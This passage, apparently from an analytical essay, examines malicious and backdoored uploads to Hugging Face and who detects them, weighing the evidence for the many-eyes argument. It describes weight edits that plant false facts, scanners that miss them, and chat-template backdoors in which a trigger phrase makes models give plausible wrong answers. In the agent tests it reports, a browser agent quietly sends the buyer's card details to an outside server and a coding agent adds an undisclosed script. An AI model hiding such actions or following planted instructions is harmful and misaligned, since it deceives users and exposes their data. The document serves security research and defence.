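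Language models may eventually do some of this work. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gives a language model a one-page summary of the change in weights. It cites an earlier attempt that flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models when each was judged alone. It also says nobody had tested enough clean models to know how often such a reviewer would raise a false alarm.

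The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* labelled three backdoored models, including versions of Phi-4-mini and Llama, as "backdoored", but it also raised false alarms on all five clean models, labelling them "suspicious". The labels separated the two groups, but because the scanner did not clear any model, a user looking for a safe one would have had nothing to choose.

Testers who know what a backdoor does may still fail to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues, a different team from the one behind DITTO, looked for triggers that are ideas, such as the year being 2028, rather than exact phrases. They assumed that the tester already knew what bad action to look for. Their methods found the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

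*SilentCall* (2026), a paper on backdoors that make AI agents secretly use tools, found that a model starts to misbehave even without the trigger if the poisoned training examples outnumber the harmless ones. An attacker who makes this mistake gives ordinary users a much better chance of noticing the problem.

#### How these checks would probably have handled PoisonGPT

PoisonGPT has no separate trigger phrase, and the question about the moon landing produces the false answer by itself. The table shows how each kind of check would probably have handled the model, based on how the check works.

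| Check | What the tester needs | Probable result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing hashes | EleutherAI's original file | Shows that the file differs |
| Fixed test questions | A question about the first moon landing | Shows the false answer |
| EditScope | Hundreds of practice edits to GPT-J | Has a good chance of naming Gagarin |
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | Misses it, because ROME leaves no poisoned training examples to reproduce |
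| Haselhorst and colleagues' method | A clean model, and test prompts about the moon landing or something similar | May rank those prompts near the top |

The cheapest check would have been enough. The more elaborate ones are useful mainly for fine-tuned models, which have no identical original.

### False answers from untouched weights

An attacker can get much the same result as PoisonGPT by adding a few lines to the chat template, without editing any weights. Fogel and colleagues tested this on 18 models from seven families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Their altered templates checked whether the user's message contained a certain phrase. If it did, the template added a hidden system instruction. Otherwise, it produced exactly the same text as the original template.

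In the first experiment, the phrase was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. The researchers asked 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, using the clean or the altered template, each with and without the phrase. The models normally got 90% right on average, but only 15% with both the phrase and the altered template. In the other two conditions, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on average.

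The wrong answers were easy to believe. One model output "doctor" when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for him. The correct answer is the priesthood.

A second experiment made the models include a web address of the attacker's choice. When the trigger was present, they included the address in about 90% of answers if it was visible and 81% if it was hidden in the formatting. None of the models included it without the trigger. The results were similar in four programs for running models.

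#### Agents that use tools

The consequences can be more serious if the model controls other software. The researchers put an altered Qwen3 model into browser-use, a program that lets a model operate a web browser, and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. The template was triggered when the card number and security code fields appeared on the checkout page. In all four trials that reached the page, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three trials that never reached a checkout, it sent nothing.

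In another test, a coding agent built a web application. When the developer said "make it production ready", the agent improved the project as requested and added a link to an outside script, which it did not mention in its explanation.

These two demonstrations used only a few trials, but larger tests on standard collections of agent tasks also found an effect. On one collection, the hidden instruction succeeded in 69% of trials with one model, 61% with another and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B usually continued with the user's task or reached the length limit on its reasoning, without detecting the attack.

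Defences that filter an agent's input from users or web pages did little to stop the attack, because the template inserts its instruction at a higher level. One defence reduced the attack's success rate on another collection from 83% to 36% for one model, but the agent could no longer complete its ordinary tasks.

#### Uploading the altered templates

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several of these files to Hugging Face. The completed scans showed no warning, and the researchers later removed the models themselves. They told Hugging Face and LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, about the problem before publishing, but neither had committed to a fix.

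Like PoisonGPT, this tested the hub's automatic checks rather than its users. The researchers do not report whether any visitor noticed the change. Their warning proved relevant when Düzgün found malicious templates in real uploads nine months after the first version of the paper appeared.

Templates are much easier to inspect than weights. A deployer can extract the template from a GGUF file and compare it line by line with the one in the original developer's repository, and Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this. Many differences will be harmless, because companies often customise templates for good reasons. The team also suggests searching for templates that check the user's words and then insert a system instruction, though an attacker could disguise the trigger phrase.

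In April 2026, the roughly 180,000 Hugging Face repositories with GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for a small team to read. If the hub reviewed each new template once and stored its fingerprint, it could handle most later uploads automatically.

### Covertly altered weights outside staged tests

None of these studies or the incident reports describes a covertly altered model found on a hub outside a staged test. Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two ready-made backdoored models from Hugging Face, but both have "backdoor" in their names, as does another model in Mithril's account, falcon-7b-backdoor.

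Political censorship in some Chinese models is perhaps the nearest thing to a hidden behaviour in a popular release. When Haselhorst and colleagues examined Qwen2.5, their method ranked sensitive topics well above chance. But Qwen2.5 is the developer's own model, and nobody has altered it without the developer's knowledge.

Covert cases may exist, because none of the hub-wide searches looked for altered weights. The tools for such a search are new, and most need a trusted reference model or assume a particular type of backdoor.

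Victims are also unlikely to report the tampering. Language models often make factual mistakes, so someone who gets one false answer will normally blame the model rather than an attacker. Thousands of people could get the same false answer without any of them having a reason to investigate.

Covert edits may still be rare, because a criminal who wants money can earn it faster with an infostealer than by changing a model's answers about history. The people with the best reasons to alter weights probably want to spread propaganda or put weaknesses into generated code, and they would benefit from staying hidden for a long time. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, think that research on poisoning and its defences does not match the threats that matter in practice, so the backdoors in laboratory tests may be a poor guide to what a real attacker would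 make.

One anonymous, unconfirmed account suggests that tampered training data, as opposed to tampered weights, might stay on a hub for months. *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset and it stayed up* claims that its writer uploaded a dataset in October 2025 meant to teach coding models to pass users' input straight to the operating system, a serious security flaw. By the writer's count, people or programs downloaded it 2,400 times before the writer reported it to Hugging Face in April 2026. The writer doesn't know whether anyone trained a model on the data or noticed what was wrong with it.

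## Who found the uploads

Researchers have described in some detail 15 incidents on Hugging Face between 2024 and 2026. Security firms and academic teams found 11 of them. Ordinary users found one, and a Reddit user may have found another in May 2026 before a security firm did.

How long an upload was online is often harder to establish than who found it. ReversingLabs gave no upload date for the two broken pickle files it found, but Help Net Security, in *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*, inferred from screenshots of the repositories that nobody noticed them for more than eight months. If so, both files were already on the hub when Zhao and colleagues copied it in July 2024, and MalHug either missed them or included them among its 91 malicious models without anyone singling them out.

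The false Qwen2 model of March 2026 is much better documented. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* lists all 12 of the repository's commits, the last of them on the afternoon of 28 March, two days before the discovery. The file had therefore been unchanged for at least about two days when the researchers found it, and any scan still marked "Queued" had been waiting for about two days. Faisal dates the uploads of the two Mir2k models with a hidden trojan to 22 and 24 November.

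### Fifteen incidents and PoisonGPT

Each row below is one discovery, which may cover several repositories.

| Upload | Time online before discovery | Finder | How the finder discovered it | Did the hub's scanners flag it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| goober2 | Unknown | JFrog, then an outside firm | Its own scanner | Unclear |
| A model from star23 | Unknown | Users | Unknown | Unknown |
| Besthpz/best, a dataset | Unknown | Zhao and colleagues | Traced data through the code | Unknown |
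| ballr7 and a second broken pickle | Over eight months | ReversingLabs | Its own scanner | No |
| lqc_model, a false Qwen2 | Three days | Ali and Case | Ran the model | No |
| test-lora-weights | About three days | Ali and Case | Ran the model | Yes |
| Six repositories from anthfu | 13 days | HiddenLayer | Followed accounts that had liked another upload | Unknown |
| Open-OSS/privacy-filter | About a day | HiddenLayer, possibly after a Reddit user | Unknown | Probably not |
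| The dataset that attacked Hugging Face | Unknown | Hugging Face | Monitored its own servers | Unknown |
| minilm-finetuned | Under an hour | Ali and Case | Ran the model | Unknown |
| aaaadsdf, a false Llama | Unknown | Ali and Case | Ran the model | Unknown |
| False Qwen2 models with a cryptominer | At most two months | Pluto Security | Found the attacker's backup files | No |
| Two models made by the ARTEX agent | Under a day | JFrog, by then a partner of the hub | Probably its scanner, then the account's other uploads | Not the second model |
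| Two models from Mir2k | Two to four days | Düzgün | Searched every GGUF repository by program | No |
| Three models from timdedid | Four to five days | Düzgün | The same search | No |
| *Listed apart:* PoisonGPT | One to two weeks | Mithril Security, which made it | Announced it | No |

PoisonGPT is a separate case because its makers revealed it themselves. The test files that Trail of Bits, JFrog, Unit 42, and Fogel and colleagues planted are separate for the same reason, and the table omits them.

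At least four of the 15 may also have been tests. The payload in goober2 connected to a research network, star23's pages carried a warning, the two broken pickles did not imitate any other model, and lqc_model came from an account with "TestingSpace" in its name. The second column of figures excludes them.

| Finder | All 15 | Without the four possible tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside security firms | 5 | 3 |
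| Academics | 5 | 4 |
| Lone researchers | 2 | 2 |
| Firms whose scanners the hub runs | 1 | 1 |
| The hub itself | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary users | 1 | 0 |

The hub is credited with the July 2026 dataset, which the company detected by monitoring its servers. Its upload scanners are not credited with any incident, although they flagged test-lora-weights. Ali and Case are credited with that one because they worked out what the file did, while the hub's label could have been another false alarm. Counting a warning as a discovery would move that incident from academics to the hub.

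If this section counted repositories instead of discoveries, the academics' share would be overwhelming. Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models, and Ali and Case found 146 in their two searches. But most of the 146 were tests with few or no downloads, so counting repositories would mainly measure how thoroughly academics had collected other people's tests.

### Why the count favours firms and researchers

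Everyone in the top three rows of the second table has a reason to publish. Security firms get publicity for their scanners, academics get a paper, and Düzgün released a free tool along with the findings. Rapid7, another security firm, says its researchers identified attackers using pickle model files on Hugging Face to install remote-access trojans. Including Rapid7 would add one to the count of outside firms.

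Hugging Face has much less reason to write about its successes. If its scanner marks a file as unsafe and the uploader deletes it an hour later, there is no incident to report. Firms prefer to describe files that the hub missed, so we can't estimate from the table how often the hub's scanners work. Only one of the 15, test-lora-weights, has a clear "Yes" in the last column, and it is in the table only because Ali and Case recorded everything they found, including what the hub had already flagged.

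Removal notices don't show who complained. The notice on PoisonGPT's page cites a breach of the site's terms. When Hugging Face removed Open-OSS/privacy-filter, it likewise told HiddenLayer that the repository had violated its terms of service. Either removal could have followed a user's report that the notice didn't mention. None of the accounts of these incidents gives the number of malware reports that users send to the hub or the share that are correct, and those two figures would be better evidence of community scrutiny than the 15 incidents are.

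The table is therefore weak evidence that users rarely notice malicious uploads. If users had caught ten, and each catch had a one in ten chance of leaving a public trace, we would expect the record to contain about one, as it does.

The hub-wide searches can't fill this gap because they find only what is still online, so they miss any upload that a user reported and the hub deleted. A researcher could get a fairer answer by scanning uploads within minutes of their being posted and recording who first commented on each of the self-declared tests. Doing this with real malware would be unethical, since it would mean leaving the file up to see whether a visitor complained.

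### A Reddit user and the false Privacy Filter

The copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter is the upload most likely to have been caught by an ordinary user. According to Tokenfeed's *A privacy filter on Hugging Face was stealing data instead*, the Reddit user charles25565 identified the malware and reported the repository to Hugging Face and Microsoft. The user posted the warning in r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run language models on their own computers.

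Tokenfeed's short, jokey summary gives no date for the Reddit post and does not mention HiddenLayer, so it doesn't show who was first. HiddenLayer wrote in the first version of its notice that it had identified the code "earlier this afternoon" on 7 May, when the repository was still online.

Two details suggest that the user worked independently. First, the user probably found the repository before the hub removed it, which had happened by early on 8 May, since people don't normally report a repository that is already gone. Second, the article describes a chain of two PowerShell commands and a program installed through the Windows task scheduler, while HiddenLayer's first notice mentions only that loader.py fetched and ran an infostealer. If Tokenfeed took the chain from the Reddit post, the user had either traced it personally or read an analysis other than that first notice. But Tokenfeed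 could have taken it from the later version of HiddenLayer's notice, which includes the full chain, in which case it isn't evidence of how the user worked.

Two parties probably found the same upload at about the same time. Even if the user was first, they may not have been an ordinary user, since someone who can understand a disguised PowerShell command may well look for malware as a hobby.

The other user report, about star23's model, is weaker evidence because the warning on the model's own page could have prompted the report. Hugging Face still blocked the model.

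Some users may also have noticed a problem and told nobody. For example, an administrator may have stopped the cryptominer on the nine machines that Pluto was watching.

### Two cases outside model repositories

Users of AI software seem to have done better in two incidents that involved ordinary code rather than models.

Ultralytics publishes the software behind the YOLO image-recognition models. In December 2024 an attacker exploited the project's automated build system to insert a cryptominer into two releases of its Python package on PyPI. A user reported on the project's GitHub page that release 8.3.41 contained code missing from the public source. Other users complained of heavy processor use, and some reportedly got warnings from Google's Colab computing service, which does not allow mining. Security firms published their detailed analyses after that discussion had started.

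The other case was ComfyUI_LLMVISION, an add-on for the image-generation program ComfyUI. In June 2024 a Reddit user warned that it was stealing browser passwords, card details and browsing history. The user had reportedly started investigating after a series of alerts about suspicious logins. Installing the add-on also installed altered copies of the OpenAI and Anthropic programming libraries, which sent the stolen data to a Discord channel.

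Both attacks gave their victims a symptom, which is where Raymond's account of debugging starts. A cryptominer slows a machine down while it runs. An infostealer normally has no visible effect, but the thief eventually has to use the stolen passwords, and a login alert can then prompt the victim to check everything installed that week. By then it is too late to protect the victim, but the discovery can protect others.

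In the Ultralytics case, users could also compare the PyPI package with a trustworthy reference, the source code on GitHub. The two were supposed to match, so any unexplained difference was a reason for alarm. A person who downloads a fine-tuned model rarely has such a reference, because fine-tuning is meant to change the weights.

The Ultralytics developers wanted to know about the attack on their project, and thousands of users already knew where to report it. Most of the malicious uploads on Hugging Face, however, came from accounts that attackers had opened to post them. A visitor who starts a discussion there is writing on the attacker's own page, where few other people are likely to see it.

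These cases support the many-eyes argument for popular projects with honest owners, when the malware causes trouble. The closest equivalent on a model hub would be malware inserted into a well-known publisher's real repository. None of the 15 incidents clearly fits that description, so users may never have had a chance to catch this kind of malware.

### Testing the premises

#### The material has to be open

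Outside firms, academics and Düzgün found 12 of the 15 uploads. They could search only because the files were public, and they didn't need permission from Hugging Face or a contract with it. HiddenLayer didn't need to log in to analyze the July 2026 intrusion.

Openness has also produced tools such as picklescan. Hugging Face lists it among the tools that "we have developed", but the link leads to a repository under a separate GitHub account, mmaitre314, so an outside programmer probably started it, though the company may have contributed since. Researchers could test picklescan because its code was public, and its maintainers fixed flaws that the researchers reported.

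Published research also helps people know what to look for. Düzgün credits the security company Pillar Security with demonstrating hidden instructions in GGUF chat templates in July 2025, and Fogel and colleagues with measuring how well the instructions work. Sixteen months after Pillar's demonstration, Düzgün found such templates in real attacks. Nobody knows whether the attackers had read the same research.

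Some of the evidence was never on the hub, such as the command that the Privacy Filter copy fetched and the script behind the timdedid models. Hugging Face usually only looks up a file's hash, but in the July intrusion it sent the files from the agent's repositories to VirusTotal. HiddenLayer notes that researchers can still get those files from VirusTotal, but only with a subscription.

#### Someone has to be able to recognise the problem

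Several uploads took relatively little skill to find. One of the ARTEX models came with a file called modeling_evil.py. In lqc_model, the reverse-shell command was in plain text inside the model file. The repository's settings also described a network that would need about 300 megabytes of weights, around 30,000 times the size of the actual file. According to the report on the model, a simple automatic comparison of the two sizes would have exposed the upload.

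Other uploads needed a specialist, such as the Mir2k models before the attacker changed their templates.

Many programmers could have recognised lqc_model, test-lora-weights or the ARTEX files within minutes of opening them, so on the whole a lack of skill doesn't explain why ordinary visitors found so little.

#### People have to look

This premise has the least support. Seven outside groups made 13 of the 15 discoveries: the firms JFrog, ReversingLabs, HiddenLayer and Pluto, two academic teams, and Düzgün. Hugging Face had more than three million public model repositories by the end of the period. Many more people load models, but hardly any of them seem to read the files.

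At least nine of the discoveries started when a program flagged something and a person then examined it, so most of the searchers didn't begin by reading files. Scanning with a program first is the only practical way to cover a hub this size. Düzgün's program checked 572,184 chat templates. One person spending two minutes on each would need about 19,000 hours, or roughly nine and a half years of full-time work.

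The few known detection times don't show the most visited uploads being caught soonest, as they should have been if ordinary users did much of the catching. ModelShield found minilm-finetuned within an hour, when it had 126 downloads. The false Qwen2 model qwen2-tiny passed 28,000 downloads, and Antipov credits the discovery of that campaign's first wave to the attacker's forgotten backup files. Detection in both cases depended on whether a specialist happened to be looking.

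One comparison does suggest that attention helps detection. The six anthfu repositories, which had almost the same loader as the fake Privacy Filter, stayed up for 13 days without any known complaint. The fake Privacy Filter reached the top of the trending list, and within about a day HiddenLayer and apparently a Reddit user had identified it. This is only one comparison, and OpenAI's name probably attracted attention too, but it is what the many-eyes argument predicts.

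The attacker had faked most of that popularity. The CyberSec Guru's *Malicious “OpenAI Privacy Filter” Hits #1 on Hugging Face* argues that real users treat trending repositories as trustworthy. A visitor who saw 667 likes could reasonably have assumed that some of the people who left them had checked the code. The fake likes made ordinary visitors less careful, but also exposed the malware to people who knew how to examine it.

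Users also tend to repeat each other's test. Raymond's argument depends on people taking many different paths to a bug, but everyone who loads the same model and asks it a question has taken the same path. If the payload has no visible effect, none of them will notice it. The specialists' methods differed much more. MalHug traced data through code, ModelShield monitored what models did, Düzgün read templates, and Pluto found an attacker's test account. Several caught files that another's method would have missed. Raymond's reasoning about parallel search fits these seven groups better than it fits the hub's millions of users.

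#### A report has to lead to removal

Hugging Face usually acted quickly once a firm or researcher reported an upload. It removed the two broken pickles in less than a day and lqc_model within two days, and it disabled the ARTEX repositories on the day they appeared. The exception is test-lora-weights, which was still available in September, months after Ali and Case reported it.

It isn't clear that an ordinary user would get the same response. HiddenLayer can send the hub's security team a technical analysis and publish it the same afternoon, while an ordinary user has to use the general reporting menu, which has no option for malware. Star23's model is the only known case in which the hub acted after a report from users alone, and one case isn't enough to judge how quickly the hub responds to such reports.

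Removal affects only the reported repository. The Qwen2 attacker returned with 19 new repositories a few days after losing the first accounts. The copy of a timdedid model that KIberblick found on Ollama outlasted the original on Hugging Face.

### Whether paid and automated searchers count as eyes

A defender of Raymond's argument can reply that a researcher at JFrog is as much an observer as a hobbyist is, and that a scanner lets one observer look at more files. Raymond needed many people who were free to look and would approach a problem differently, but he never required them to be unpaid or to read every line unaided.

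The reply is right about the value of access. Hugging Face already had its own scanners and agreements with outside firms, but people without one of those agreements found most of the uploads in the table. If the hub had let only its chosen partners inspect files, ReversingLabs, HiddenLayer, Pluto, both academic teams and Düzgün could not have examined them. The partners might eventually have found some of the same uploads, but their scanners had already failed to flag several of them.

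Help Net Security reports that JFrog describes the hub as a playground for researchers and for bug hunters seeking rewards. The news site calls this a good thing because criminals are surely trying the same methods. These test uploads reveal weaknesses early, but they also put working exploits on the hub, some of which would have given a stranger control of a visitor's machine.

But this reply changes the argument. In the ordinary version, a model becomes safer as more people use it. If specialists find the malicious uploads, safety depends on how many specialists there are, what they search for and who pays them. Adding a hundred thousand users would then do very little for safety, but one more person like Düzgün could reveal a category of attack that nobody was checking for.

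Specialists also search where they have a result to publish or a product to sell. Ten of the 15 discoveries came from scanning Hugging Face for code or templates, assuming JFrog found the first ARTEX model that way. Smaller hubs such as ModelScope and Ollama got much less attention. The main exception is Ali and Case's scan of ModelScope and Kaggle. Nobody has searched a whole hub for covertly altered weights, even though anyone may download the hub's weights.
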